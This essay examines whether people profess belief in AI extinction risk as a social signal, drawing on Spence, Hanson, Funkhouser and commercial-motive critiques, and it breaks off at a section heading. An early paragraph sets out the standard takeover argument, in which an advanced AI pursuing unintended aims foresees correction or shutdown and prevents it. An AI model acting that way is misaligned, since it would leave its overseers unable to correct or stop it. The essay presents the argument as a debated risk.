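# Signalling explanations of belief in AI extinction risk

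## What is a signalling explanation of a belief?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but leaders of Meta did not sign.

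Most of the argument over warnings of extinction from AI is about whether they are right, but a smaller dispute is about why people give them. Some critics hold that people profess concern because of what it shows others about them, for instance that they are clever or that they prize intelligence. This is a signalling explanation. Economists and biologists use "signal" to mean an act or statement that leads observers to infer a hidden trait or attitude of the person who makes it. A signalling explanation of a belief looks at what the believer gains when other people notice the belief. One can also ask what people gain when others notice that they dismiss the risk.

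AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. The usual argument for taking it seriously has several steps, all of which critics dispute. Companies may build systems more capable than people at most tasks, including planning and science. Such a system may pursue aims that its builders did not intend, because nobody knows how to specify or instil aims exactly. People would then want to correct it or switch it off, but a system that plans well could foresee this and prevent it, because it could not achieve its aims once switched off. If those aims are incompatible with human survival, people would die.

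An observer can learn little from a signature on the 2023 statement about whether the signer accepts that argument, because the statement gives no mechanism, probability or date. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told CBS that there were "numerous pathways" to disaster, including AI-designed bioweapons, as Bova (2023) reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. Someone who worries only about terrorists using a capable chatbot could sign, and so could someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and finds that too high. An observer might still conclude that the signer can follow an abstract argument about machines that do not exist yet, or that she sides with the people who worry and against those who laugh at them. Economists have a fairly exact way of working out whether such conclusions are sound, which depends on who else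 would have been willing to sign.

### Spence's job market

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. Every applicant has a reason to claim to be productive, so the claim alone doesn't help the employer. But the employer can see how much education each applicant has. Spence asked when an employer could use education to judge applicants' productivity, even if it taught them nothing useful.

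In an invented example, half of the applicants for a job are able and half are not. Being thought able is worth 10 to anyone, and being thought less able is worth 0. Getting a degree takes time, money and effort, a burden of 4 for able applicants and 12 for the others, who have to struggle for it. Able applicants gain 10 − 4 = 6 by getting the degree, while the others would end up with 10 − 12 = −2 and so don't get one. An employer who guessed that graduates are able hires some and finds that the guess was correct, so the arrangement continues. The degree is a costly signal, which observers believe because it is harder to get for those who lack the trait than for those who have it.

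An expensive signal achieves this only if it is worth sending for the able but not for the others, so the figure of 10 has to lie between the two costs. The table shows what happens as the costs change, assuming that observers value a sender at 10 times the probability that the sender is able.

| Cost to the able | Cost to the others | Who sends the signal | What observers learn about a sender |
|---|---|---|---|
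| 4 | 12 | All of the able, none of the others | The sender is able |
| 4 | 6 | All of the able, about two in three of the others | A 60 per cent chance of ability, up from 50 |
| 4 | 4 | Everyone | Nothing |
| 12 | 20 | No one | There are no senders to learn about |

When the cost to the less able falls to 6, some of them start to take the degree. Each one lowers the degree's value, and no more of them take it once it is worth only 6, the same as its cost to them. When the degree costs everyone 4, everyone takes it. It is then worth only 5, the value of an average applicant, and no longer helps observers tell who is more able. Nobody drops out, because observers would assume that anyone without a degree was less able.

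Spence's own example has the same structure. Workers produce either 1 or 2, and a level of education *y* costs the less productive *y* and the more productive *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches some threshold *y*\* and 1 to everybody else. The less productive workers get no education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, and the more productive workers reach the threshold if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 satisfies both conditions. Nothing in the model favours one of these thresholds over another, so which credential serves as the signal depends partly on what people happen to expect. If the supposed signal is an opinion, a group may likewise have settled on an odd one when many others would have worked as well.

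For a signature on the 2023 statement to show cleverness in this way, signing would have to be harder for other people than for clever ones. Signing itself took little effort, since the organisers confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact. The remaining possible difficulty is embarrassment. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the statement's preamble, which included the remark that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. The organisers had some interest in making a signature look brave, but even if they were right, looking foolish for a week is easier to bear for a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, than for a doctoral student. Willingness to risk embarrassment would therefore be a sign of eminence, which Hinton and Bengio were already known to have, and it reveals very little about an unknown signatory's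 intelligence. The famous names probably also made it easier for the next person to say the same thing in public, and by Spence's reasoning a statement that is easier to make is a weaker signal.

### When talk is cheap

Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make, whether or not it is true. If both costs in the example drop to zero, every applicant says he is able, so the employer ignores the claim.

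Yet costless statements are often informative. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, describes a game in which one player sees how a coin has landed and sends a message to another player, who has to guess. Both win if the guess is correct. Even if they start without a shared language, they settle on a code if they play often enough and learn the results. The second player can then learn exactly how the coin landed from a costless message. The code works because neither player has anything to gain by misleading the other.

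Companies that publish ethical principles, by contrast, profit from looking responsible whether or not they are. Rosenstock argues that such declarations cannot by themselves signal ethical intent, and would do so only if companies that made them reliably behaved better. In biology, Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle is a stronger doctrine, which holds that a signal must be costly to be honest. *Maynard Smith revisited*, a paper on computer models of signalling, cites an experiment based on blue jays in which honesty persisted while signals cost a lot and disappeared when they cost little. This experiment suggests that the principle has force when interests do not coincide, although the coin game shows that it is too strong when they do.

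A claim that is easy to make can still be credible if the speaker has a reputation to lose. Spence limited his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build one. A well-known scientist has a reputation and loses it by raising false alarms. This should make Hinton's claims more credible than a stranger's, and on most subjects it does. But reputation restrains only claims that people can later check. No observation in the next few years can refute a warning of extinction that has no date, and if the warning comes true, nobody will be left to credit its author. A flat denial is equally safe, because the denier seems right as long as people survive, and nobody will be left to blame him if he is wrong. So reputation puts rather little pressure on either side of this debate.

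### Showing a trait and showing an allegiance

In *Are Beliefs Like Clothes?*, the economist Robin Hanson applied this way of thinking to opinions. He observed that clothes keep people warm and also show others who they are, and that display matters more as the weather gets milder. Beliefs likewise guide action and make an impression. Hanson expected accuracy to matter most where a mistake hurts the person who makes it, as in an engineering project. He expected the impression to matter most where many people are interested and nobody is personally harmed by their own error, as with large elections or abstract scientific questions. For most people, AI extinction risk is a subject of the second kind. An accountant who misjudges the risk is no more likely to die from it than if she had judged it correctly. A minister who has to regulate AI companies is more exposed to the consequences of being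 wrong.

Hanson's examples include beliefs that signal a person's attributes and beliefs that signal what the person cares about. The belief that UFOs are bunk can show a scientific education, while the belief that the local team will do well shows attachment to a place, which anyone can have. In the case of AI, the corresponding messages are "I am clever" and "I value cleverness". These should be kept apart because either can be true without the other. For example, a person of ordinary ability may admire intelligence above everything.

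The two messages also become credible in different ways. A performance shows ability only if it is hard for people who lack that ability. Explaining to a sceptical specialist why a capable AI system might resist correction would qualify, because a quick thinker can prepare for it in an afternoon, while a slow one risks humiliation. A statement shows allegiance only if making it is unpleasant for people who do not share the attitude, but it need not be difficult. *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling* (Funkhouser, 2021) gives the example of Americans who show that they are Republicans by denying climate change. Denial takes no talent, but it annoys outsiders, and people who have already chosen the company of Republicans can tolerate that more easily than people who have not.

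By this standard, a one-sentence statement that anyone can understand is a poor way to show intelligence but a fairly good way to show which side the speaker is on. The critics' claim about AI covers both signals, intelligence and allegiance, and adds a view about why mental work deserves high pay.

Westra, in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, argues that people use two concepts of belief in everyday life. They use one to track what somebody takes to be true, so that they can predict what she will do, and the other to identify her socially. When told that a colleague expects AI to kill everyone, one listener may wonder whether she still pays into a pension, while another may just classify her as a certain type of person. The speaker doesn't control which group observers place her in. Hanson (1997), in *Re: Are Beliefs Like Clothes?*, pointed out that all sorts of people send any given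 signal and that an observer can respond only to the average sender. Someone who signed a statement on AI risk after spending a year on the technical literature gets the same reception as someone who signed because a friend had, unless the observer knows more about her.

### How a sincere belief can be a signal

People accused of signalling usually mean what they say, and tend to reply that they do, but a sincere statement can still be a signal. Spence's student "need not think of himself as signaling". He may enrol because graduates earn more or because he likes books, and the employer draws the same inference either way.

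Opinions that work as signals also tend to be sincere because most people find it hard to keep saying one thing while believing another. If this took no effort, people could hold accurate beliefs in private and express fashionable ones in company. Hanson compared this to wearing a parka unseen beneath a bikini, which, if it were possible, might make bikinis fashionable in the Arctic. When a group rewards an opinion, the easiest way to express it convincingly is to hold it.

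Hanson and Kevin Simler wrote a book on this point, *The Elephant in the Brain*. In an interview for Conversations with Tyler, *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018), Hanson summarised its thesis that in many areas of life people name one purpose, such as going to school to learn, but mostly pursue a more selfish one, often showing off. In a passage that Eliason quotes, the book presents self-deception as a strategy, because people who do not know their own selfish motives can hide them from others more easily.

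The philosopher Eric Funkhouser developed the signalling account most closely concerned with belief. He started from the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. On that theory, a man benefits from an inflated view of himself when other people come to share it. Funkhouser noticed, as he recounts on his website *the signaling mind*, that people treat a believer differently whether or not they adopt the belief themselves. An AI executive who wants investors to think his product is immensely powerful has to persuade them, so he isn't signalling in Funkhouser's sense. A dinner guest who talks about AI risk to seem deep is signalling, because she can succeed even if nobody at the table is persuaded.

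In "Beliefs as signals" (2017), Funkhouser defined a signal as something that design or selection has successfully fitted to communicate information, so that a receiver will detect it and change its behaviour. The selection can happen through biology, learning or culture. This definition is usefully narrower than the everyday one, because nearly every belief reveals something about its holder. A person with firm opinions about the Treaty of Westphalia has probably studied history, but nobody supposes that she holds them in order to show it. *Explaining costly religious practices*, which deals with signalling accounts of religion, sets out two further requirements. Sender and receiver must get payoffs from what they do, and their behaviour must shift towards whatever has the higher payoff. A signalling explanation of belief in AI extinction risk therefore requires that people who voice the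 belief get something for doing so, and that this reward draws them, or others, towards voicing or holding it.

Funkhouser lists four ways in which this can happen, and signalling explains much more in some than in others. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent. She may begin to mention it at parties without changing her estimate, in which case signalling explains only her conversation. She may gradually raise her estimate to 20 per cent because the higher figure gets more attention. The set of believers may change around her, as people who dislike the image drop the opinion and people who like it keep it. Or a newcomer with no view may take up the belief because of how it looks. Critics usually have this last case in mind, and it is the only one in which signalling explains why someone formed the belief at all.

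He also expects people to use beliefs as signals only when they have no easier or more credible method. This counts against the simplest form of the charge. Hinton has a Turing Award, and most AI researchers have degrees, publications and good salaries, all of which demonstrate ability better than an alarming opinion does. Allegiance is harder to document, so a belief may be the best evidence of it that a person can offer.

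Writers disagree about whether a belief adopted for how it looks to others is really a belief. *Belief as Attire* (Read the Sequences) reserves "proper belief" for what controls a person's expectations, and treats professing, cheering and wearing an opinion as a group uniform as arguably not belief. Funkhouser insists that the signals he describes are genuine beliefs which affect votes and moral judgements, though in *Thoughts for Sale* (2022), an essay for Cardiff University, he adds that people are not aware of why they hold them. If *Belief as Attire* is right, a person's choices should show that she does not really hold the belief, because she will go on living as if she did not. On Funkhouser's view they may not show this, since someone who took up the belief for social reasons can still act on it.

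Signalling can explain both a belief and its opposite, so the theory needs to be applied with restraint. Asked in the interview for a rough figure, Hanson guessed that signalling accounts for "well over 90 percent" of human behaviour in a rich society. If he is anywhere near right, fear of AI and scorn for that fear are both partly signalling, so finding it in the fear is unremarkable. In his own example, people show independence of mind by believing in alien visitors, or a scientific education by disbelieving in them. Likewise, people can seem far-sighted by worrying about AI, or level-headed by dismissing the worry.

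### Why people say it, why they believe it, and whether it is true

Suppose a software engineer tells her friends over dinner that AI will probably kill everyone. We can ask why she said it, why she believes it (if she does), and whether it is true. She may have said it to impress her friends, to warn them, or because somebody asked. She may believe it because she has read a good deal, has worried friends, or is gloomy about everything. Whether it is true depends on machines and the people who build them, and her motives are no evidence about either. Any combination of answers is possible. For example, she might have reached the view by patient study and brought it up to show off, or she might be bluffing and happen to be right. A professed belief is what a person says she believes, which may differ from what guides her expectations and choices.

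Simler's essay *Crony Beliefs*, published on Melting Asphalt, compares some beliefs to a mayor's nephew whom a company hires to stay on good terms with the council. The nephew may still be good at the job. Likewise, a "crony belief" is one that people hold mainly for its social rewards, but it need not be false. Simler accuses almost everyone who has a view on climate change, believers and deniers alike, of holding it in this way, since hardly anybody can act on the view and benefit from being right. He adds that no appeal to evidence or sincerity can rebut the accusation. He is right about sincerity, for the reasons Hanson gave, but he goes too far about evidence. If a woman studies the subject and reaches a conclusion that loses her friends and gains her nothing, that is some reason to think social rewards did not produce it. Simler concedes that outsiders can never be certain what caused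 a particular belief, and he advises sticking to generalisations.

A signalling motive affects how much weight a listener should give to what someone says. If the engineer would have voiced the same fear whether the danger was large or small, her words carry no information about the danger, and her friends should neither raise nor lower the estimate they had before dinner. Someone who raised his estimate because of the 2023 signatures, and then learned that every signatory was posing, should return to his earlier figure. The same applies to someone who was reassured by a confident sceptic and later learned that the sceptic would have sounded just as confident whatever the danger.

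## What does the claim about intelligence and high wages say?

In the extinction argument, AI defeats people because it is more intelligent than they are. A person who accepts this seems to treat intelligence as what decides who controls the world, and so to rank it above strength, courage or kindness. If intelligence matters that much, the people who are paid for it, such as programmers and lawyers, do the most valuable work and deserve their salaries and standing. So when an actuary says at dinner that AI may kill everyone, her friends learn that she values intelligence like her own and thinks it deserves high pay.

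This claim has no known author, although critics have published several of its parts, usually to make some other point. Robin Hanson seems the obvious candidate because he explains most behaviour by signalling and has argued about AI for years, but his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the extinction argument, was about how fast an AI could improve itself, according to the foreword to their collected exchanges. In a 2022 essay, quoted in the LessWrong post *Robin Hanson asks "Why Not Wait On AI Risk?"*, he compared fears about AI with fears about immigrants and about young people who question tradition. He concluded that the issue was "much more about change in general than about AI in particular". This isn't a signalling explanation, because people can dislike change without telling anybody.

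Hanson came closer to making the claim in his 2018 interview for Conversations with Tyler, when Tyler Cowen asked whether the rationality community was mainly about virtue signalling. This community is a loose network of people who try to reason better, and some of the earliest worry about AI came from it. Hanson replied that people like to collect signs of "I'm smarter than you", and he feared that members of such a group end up showing off that they know Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities. Fear of AI could be another such sign, but Hanson mentioned neither AI nor salaries in his answer. The full claim is therefore best treated as a hypothesis that someone could hold.

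### Do worriers overrate intelligence?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that worriers "overrate the concept of intelligence". He calls this an understandable bias, because many of them are clever. A Go player sees the whole board and the rules never change, but nobody acting in the real world has either advantage. Ball cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem, which is that the information needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people. He argues that a superintelligent machine would face the same problem, along with scarce resources and an uncertain future. To attack people it would need weapons, and people would notice it acquiring them. Ball also repeats a remark by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, that the very smartest people do not run the world.

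LeCun's remark is weaker than it sounds, because very large differences in intelligence may matter a great deal even if small ones matter little. The smartest person is only slightly more capable than the average person when both are compared with a chimpanzee, and chimpanzees have no say in how people treat them.

Hanson's objection is harder to answer. He told the writer Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023), that any ordinary corporation is already in a sense a superintelligence, since it can do far more than any individual. Corporations also improve themselves, but slowly, and none has taken over the world. He added that a fund which bought shares in the smartest companies would earn no more than other funds, because investors have already put their money where returns are best. This is good evidence that a little more intelligence is not an unusually good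 investment today, but it doesn't show what a great deal more would do. Hanania raised the worry that people improve their societies far faster than chimpanzees do. Hanson put the chance that a fast AI take-off ends the world below 1 per cent.

Many people who fear AI could accept most of Ball's points about planning and still be afraid. One reader replied beneath his article that the argument assumes a system could be extremely capable and have harmful goals, not that intelligence produces a wish to dominate. The word "intelligence" may not be necessary. The LessWrong post *The Futility of Intelligence* recommends replacing it with "magic", so that an AI uses magic to acquire vast powers within weeks, which shows how little the original sentence explained. Replacing it instead with a list of abilities, such as finding flaws in software, persuading people and designing viruses, makes the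 argument easier to check. Somebody who fears a machine with those abilities need not have any opinion about the importance of intelligence in general.

Other critics doubt that intelligence is a single general ability that could be overrated. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* answers them with correlations, which measure how closely two scores go together, with 1 being a perfect match. Verbal and mathematical ability correlate at 0.72, and the grip strength of a person's two hands at 0.76, so intelligence is a useful concept in the same way that strength is. That seems right, but it also counts against the claim about wages, because people often talk about strength, and even fear stronger animals, and nobody concludes that they think weightlifters deserve more money.

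Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023) offers a reason why educated people in particular might be impressed by AI. People usually use "intelligence" to mean what they do consciously, like language, logic and science, but most of what makes an organism competent happens outside its awareness. Birds, for example, fly without any theory of aerodynamics. A machine that can write an essay therefore strikes people as remarkable, even chilling. If this is correct, an essayist should find a chatbot more alarming than a plumber does, because the chatbot can do the essayist's work.

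Neither this account nor Ball's depends on an audience. Someone who has done well because of their intelligence may overestimate what a more intelligent machine could do, even if nobody else knows what they believe. Ball describes a bias, and a signalling explanation would also have to include what the person gains when others notice the belief.

### From power to worth

The next step, from "intelligence is powerful" to "intelligence is what makes people valuable", has some history behind it. A New Atlantis article on AI research quotes the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's attack on the idea that a single number can rank everyone by "intrinsic and unalterable mental worth". According to the article, believers in general intelligence have often also believed in explicit scales of personal value. A listener who knows this history might reasonably suspect that a person who talks a lot about superintelligence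 also ranks people by IQ.

The extinction argument, however, separates intelligence from worth. It depends on what philosophers of AI call the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a machine could be brilliant and still pursue something worthless or cruel. Someone who thought intelligence was the measure of worth should expect a superintelligent machine to be wise, and might be glad to let it govern. People who worry about extinction think instead that intelligence is powerful and dangerous, so a careful listener would not conclude that they admire it.

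Careless listeners may draw that conclusion anyway, and impressing them matters too. In the same interview, Hanson complained that audiences are so ignorant that people can impress them with stupid things. But a display that works only on people who misunderstand the argument should become less effective as they learn more about it. It should also appeal less to speakers whose friends already understand the argument, as the friends of people who worry about AI often do.

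The claim also has trouble accounting for the many worriers who belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out which ways of helping others do the most good. In a 2022 talk quoted in *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (New Savanna, 2023), Cowen asked why "historically, sociologically" the worry about AI had become entwined with giving to fight malaria. A wish to defend high pay seems unlikely to explain the connection. As Hanson mentioned, some effective altruists commit themselves to giving away 10 per cent of their income and can show one another their tax returns. They may well feel that they earned the money fairly, but a person who mainly wanted to say so could do it without giving so much away.

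### From worth to wages

Intelligence could be both powerful and admirable without being expensive, because a wage depends on how scarce a skill is as well as on how useful it is. Suppose a company pays an analyst 150,000 a year because few people can do her job, and a machine then does it equally well for 1,500. Her analysis is as useful as before, but the company will no longer pay anybody much more than 1,500 for it.

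The extinction argument assumes that engineers will build such machines. Hanson described one version on The Jim Rutt Show: computer copies of human brains that can do almost any job and that factories can produce as fast as anyone wants. In his scenario, people lose their jobs, and the number of copies grows until wages fall to near subsistence. Somebody who expects machines to surpass human beings at science and planning should expect her own salary to fall at least somewhat, unless extinction comes first, so it would be strange to adopt this belief to defend that salary.

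One possible answer is that demand for mental work has no fixed limit, so cheap intelligence might create so many new uses that people who work alongside the machines earn more than before. Or the worried engineer might own shares in an AI company and grow rich while his wages fall. In either case, his income would come from working with scarce machines or owning them, which wouldn't show that human mental work deserves its present price.

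A better answer is that the claim should be about pride. A programmer can say that her kind of work is so important that a machine able to do it could end the world. This flatters her whether or not she keeps her job, and it may appeal most when she fears losing it. The explanation is coherent, but it is now about the status of an occupation rather than its pay, so a badly paid mathematician could make the same boast.

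People who want to protect their pay can do so more directly by denying that machines can do the work. May, in *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments*, says that AI may soon devalue the "cognitive capital" of cultural elites and lower their social status. He thinks this gives intellectuals a strong need to condemn AI, and that they use whatever arguments they can find. He calls this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one has a reason to want. A translator who insists that chatbots produce only rubbish has such a reason, so a threat to salaries can motivate scorn for AI as easily as fear of it.

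A professional who fears losing her job to AI could also favour the extinction argument because it might persuade governments to stop AI first. Warning a minister about extinction is more respectable than complaining about lost fees. This seems to be the most plausible way for wages to be part of the explanation. But it is an explanation by self-interest, not signalling, because she would be aiming to change policy, and her plan would work just as well if nobody drew any conclusion about her character.

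### Why not optimism?

People who think AI will be wonderful rate intelligence at least as highly as people who think it will be lethal. Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm a16z, argues in an essay for the firm that smarter people do better in income and occupational status, among other things. He states the link between intelligence and high pay much more plainly than the extinction argument does. He also expects AI to improve on anything people now do with their natural intelligence, and to help them cure all diseases and travel between the stars. A lawyer who wants to show that she prizes intelligence could agree with him instead of predicting extinction.

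An example with invented figures shows what must be true for the claim to hold. Suppose 100 people prize intelligence above other traits, 100 others do not, and the two groups talk about AI as follows.

| | Warn of extinction | Predict abundance | Say neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who prize intelligence | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 who do not | 10 | 20 | 70 |

A listener who knows nothing else about a speaker puts the chance that she prizes intelligence at 50 per cent. If she warns of extinction, the chance rises to 67 per cent (20 of the 30 people who give that warning prize intelligence). If she predicts abundance, it also rises to 67 per cent (40 of 60). Both statements are twice as common among people who prize intelligence as among people who don't, so they are equally good evidence of the attitude. Wanting to show that she prizes intelligence would then give her no reason to warn of extinction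 rather than predict abundance.

Belief in doom would be a better signal than optimism only if it were more concentrated among people who prize intelligence. It might be, because the extinction argument depends on intelligence being enough to overcome all human resistance, while many people look forward to AI because they like gadgets. But many others fear AI because they distrust large companies or have been influenced by films such as *The Terminator*, and they may not value intelligence highly. Without figures for both groups, there is no reason to expect belief in doom to be the better signal.

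Among people who work on AI, the two attitudes can be hard to separate. In The Money Illusion's *Melancholia 2*, an economist describes spending time with such people in the San Francisco Bay Area, where he found a sense that the present world would soon give way to a better one or to extinction. On existential risk, he says, it often seemed "as if the optimists were the pessimists, and vice versa", because humanity's best hope was that the enthusiasts had overestimated the technology. He warns that the people he met were not a representative sample. If his impression is accurate, though, both camps think that clever people in one city are deciding the fate of the world. That belief is equally flattering to both, so it can't explain why only some of these people are afraid.

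The wish to seem concerned for others could explain belief in AI doom better than the wish to seem intelligent. People who discuss AI risk online have suggested that AI research is partly a display of intelligence, and that work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, adds a display of virtue. On this reading, builders and worriers both look clever, but worriers also look responsible. Optimists can look kind too, since they promise to cure diseases, but they can't so easily look as if they are giving something up. This is a reasonable account of why someone might choose doom, but the wish to seem intelligent doesn't explain that choice, because builders share it.

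Excitement might also draw people to the belief in extinction risk, especially people at the edge of the field. Much work with AI consists of labelling images and extracting text from documents, and someone who does it may prefer to feel that she is helping to prevent a catastrophe. But believing that she is helping to cure cancer could make the work feel just as exciting.

### What could a listener learn?

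Someone who thinks intelligence is overrated can easily say that AI might kill everyone, since she may be thinking of a careless army or a greedy company. The short warning is therefore nearly useless as a sign that she values intelligence. A long technical argument takes more effort to learn, and few people would learn one unless they enjoyed that sort of reasoning. Making the argument would show that she likes abstract reasoning, but we still wouldn't know her views on salaries.

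Hanson said that a group holds to a goal more reliably when members can check one another, as they can with donations, and that they have no comparable way to check whether somebody is rational. Valuing intelligence is as hard to verify as being rational, so a group that rewarded it would have to rely on outward signs, and fear of AI could be one. But outsiders can copy a sign as soon as they learn what it is, and newspapers have covered fear of AI widely since 2023.

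The message about pay is especially likely to get lost. A listener would have to infer from the warning that the speaker thinks intelligence is decisive, then that she values it above other traits, and then that she approves of high salaries for mental work. If listeners made each inference 60 per cent of the time, only about one in five would make all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.22). Funkhouser expects people to use beliefs as signals only when they lack an easier method, which counts against the claim here, since anyone who thinks that lawyers deserve their fees can say so.

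Signals need not work through conscious reasoning. Hanson's estimate that well over 90 per cent of behaviour is signalling includes unconscious signalling, and when the economist Bryan Caplan asked him to count only the conscious kind, he cut it to 30 per cent or less. Perhaps listeners have noticed that people who fear AI tend to be highly paid and good at mathematics, and treat the fear as a sign that someone belongs to that group. In that case the content of the belief would hardly matter, because any opinion common in the group would work as well, including a preference for a particular programming language.

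Some listeners associate the belief with intelligence. Hanania writes that his rule of thumb to "trust smart-seeming arrogant doomers" conflicted with another, to trust Robin Hanson. The first rule suggests that confidently predicting doom can make someone seem intelligent, at least to Hanania. But it was Yudkowsky's manner that Hanania found charming, and Hanson earned as much respect by arguing the opposite. Both men had explained their reasons at length, so an observer could judge their ability from those explanations, whichever side they took.

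Deference to clever people can also link the belief to regard for intelligence. A contributor to Econlib (2017) admitted to possibly knowing nothing about AI and declined to be reassured until people like Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates were. People who reason this way will worry more the more they respect famous minds. This would produce the correlation the claim predicts, even though they have only taken advice from people they consider better informed.

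The critics can be signalling too. Hanson told Cowen that he had once written about "the cynic's conundrum", which is that the most plausible explanation for a cynic attributing low motives to other people is that he has low motives himself. A person who says that worriers are clever people in love with cleverness signals that he is more down to earth than they are, and perhaps that he has noticed something they missed. He risks little by saying it, because hardly anyone will ask him to prove it. He may still be right, but this is a reason to ask him for predictions.

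### Who should be worried if the claim is right?

The claim is about what people profess, so the predictions below concern who says that AI might cause extinction. They apply to people outside the AI industry. AI researchers earn high salaries from mental work, but many also have a career stake, meaning income, funding or professional standing that depends on whether others take the risk seriously. Whether or not they are worried, their views have too many possible explanations to be good evidence about the claim.

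| Compare people by | The claim predicts more concern among | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | High earners whose pay comes from mental work | Concern is level or falls as such pay rises |
| Education | People with more schooling, above all where degrees lead to high pay | School-leavers are as worried as graduates |
| Occupation | Lawyers, consultants and programmers outside AI | Builders, carers and farm workers are as worried |
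| Regard for intelligence | People who rank it above kindness or courage, at every level of income | Concern is unrelated to the ranking |
| Views on pay | People who think high salaries for mental work are deserved | People who think them unfair are as worried |

Income alone is a poor test of the claim, because the source of the money matters. A footballer or a landlord may be richer than any lawyer but has no reason to defend the pay of people who think for a living. A test also has to separate education from income. A philosophy lecturer on a modest salary has every reason to exalt intelligence but little pay to justify, while a well-paid lawyer has both motives. If the two are equally worried about AI, the part of the claim about wages is unnecessary, because regard for intelligence could explain the worry by itself.

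The most direct test is to compare people who earn different amounts but value intelligence equally. If high earners are more worried about AI mainly because they value intelligence more, then most of the difference in worry between a lawyer and a carer should disappear when both value it equally. If the lawyer is still much more worried, something else about lawyers is responsible, such as what they read or whom they know.

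A positive result would still need careful interpretation, because Ball's bias and deference to famous scientists would also make people who prize intelligence more worried. These people may also simply be more willing to believe that AI will become very powerful, which would increase the number of hopeful people as well as fearful ones. A survey should therefore ask those who expect AI to surpass human beings whether they expect extinction or abundance. The claim requires that, within this group, people who prize intelligence lean towards expecting extinction.

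## What other explanations compete with signalling?

People may say they fear AI for reasons unrelated to what others think of their character. They may run a company that sells AI, earn a salary for studying its dangers, have friends who all worry about it, or find the argument for the risk convincing. These explanations differ in who gains from the belief and how, so they predict that different people will hold it.

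### Selling AI and shutting out rivals

Many critics think the motive is commercial. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) compared campaigners for AI regulation with supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists wanted the ban because they believed alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from it because they had no legal competitors. In his view, the Baptists of AI sincerely expect a catastrophe. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software. On a podcast quoted by Fortune (2023), he said big companies want "a government-protected cartel", with rules that only a firm with fleets of lawyers could satisfy.

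Regulation can protect large companies if obeying a rule costs every company about the same. Suppose a new rule costs 20 million dollars a year to obey. A company with revenue of 20 billion loses 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with revenue of 5 million has to close. The large company may then gain more from reduced competition than it spends on compliance. Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He points out that the same banks are now much larger. They might have grown without the law, though, so their size doesn't show that it protected them.

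Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, lists further ways to profit from warnings about AI in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch. Investors may conclude that a technology able to destroy the world must be very valuable. Alarming statements are cheap publicity, and they let a company present its own product as the safe one. People who sell compliance services gain from new rules. Ng has also seen people give a mild warning, receive attention and praise, and go on to give stronger warnings. He thinks some then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. This is close to signalling, since the reward comes from how an audience treats the speaker.

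The commercial motives are not signalling, because they depend on persuading investors or legislators, regardless of what those people think of the executive. The bootlegger story also needs sincere believers, the Baptists, to give the bootleggers cover. It can explain why a fear reaches Congress, but not why the Baptists have that fear.

For years, most of the companies with the most AI to sell played down fears about it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear helped to sell AI. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, grew in value from 421 billion dollars to 3.4 trillion in the two years after the release of ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, and compared it to a microwave oven. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg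 of Meta called such fears "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

A defender of the hype account can reply that these companies already had customers and capital, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic began small and needed attention. This version predicts that a company will warn loudly at first and then grow quieter, and Sam Altman's statements up to 2024 fit it. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction. But a sincere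 executive might also grow quieter once he had investors, lawyers and regulators to think about. One employee of a leading AI company also reports that junior staff discuss extinction much more than executives do, which would be odd if the purpose were publicity.

The companies' record on regulation is mixed. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Companies trying to form a cartel might have welcomed it. In September 2026, however, OpenAI asked for binding national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). A company may well oppose a law that exposes it to lawsuits and favour one that mostly burdens others. Executives could act on this ordinary self-interest whatever they believed about extinction.

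### What a pause reveals

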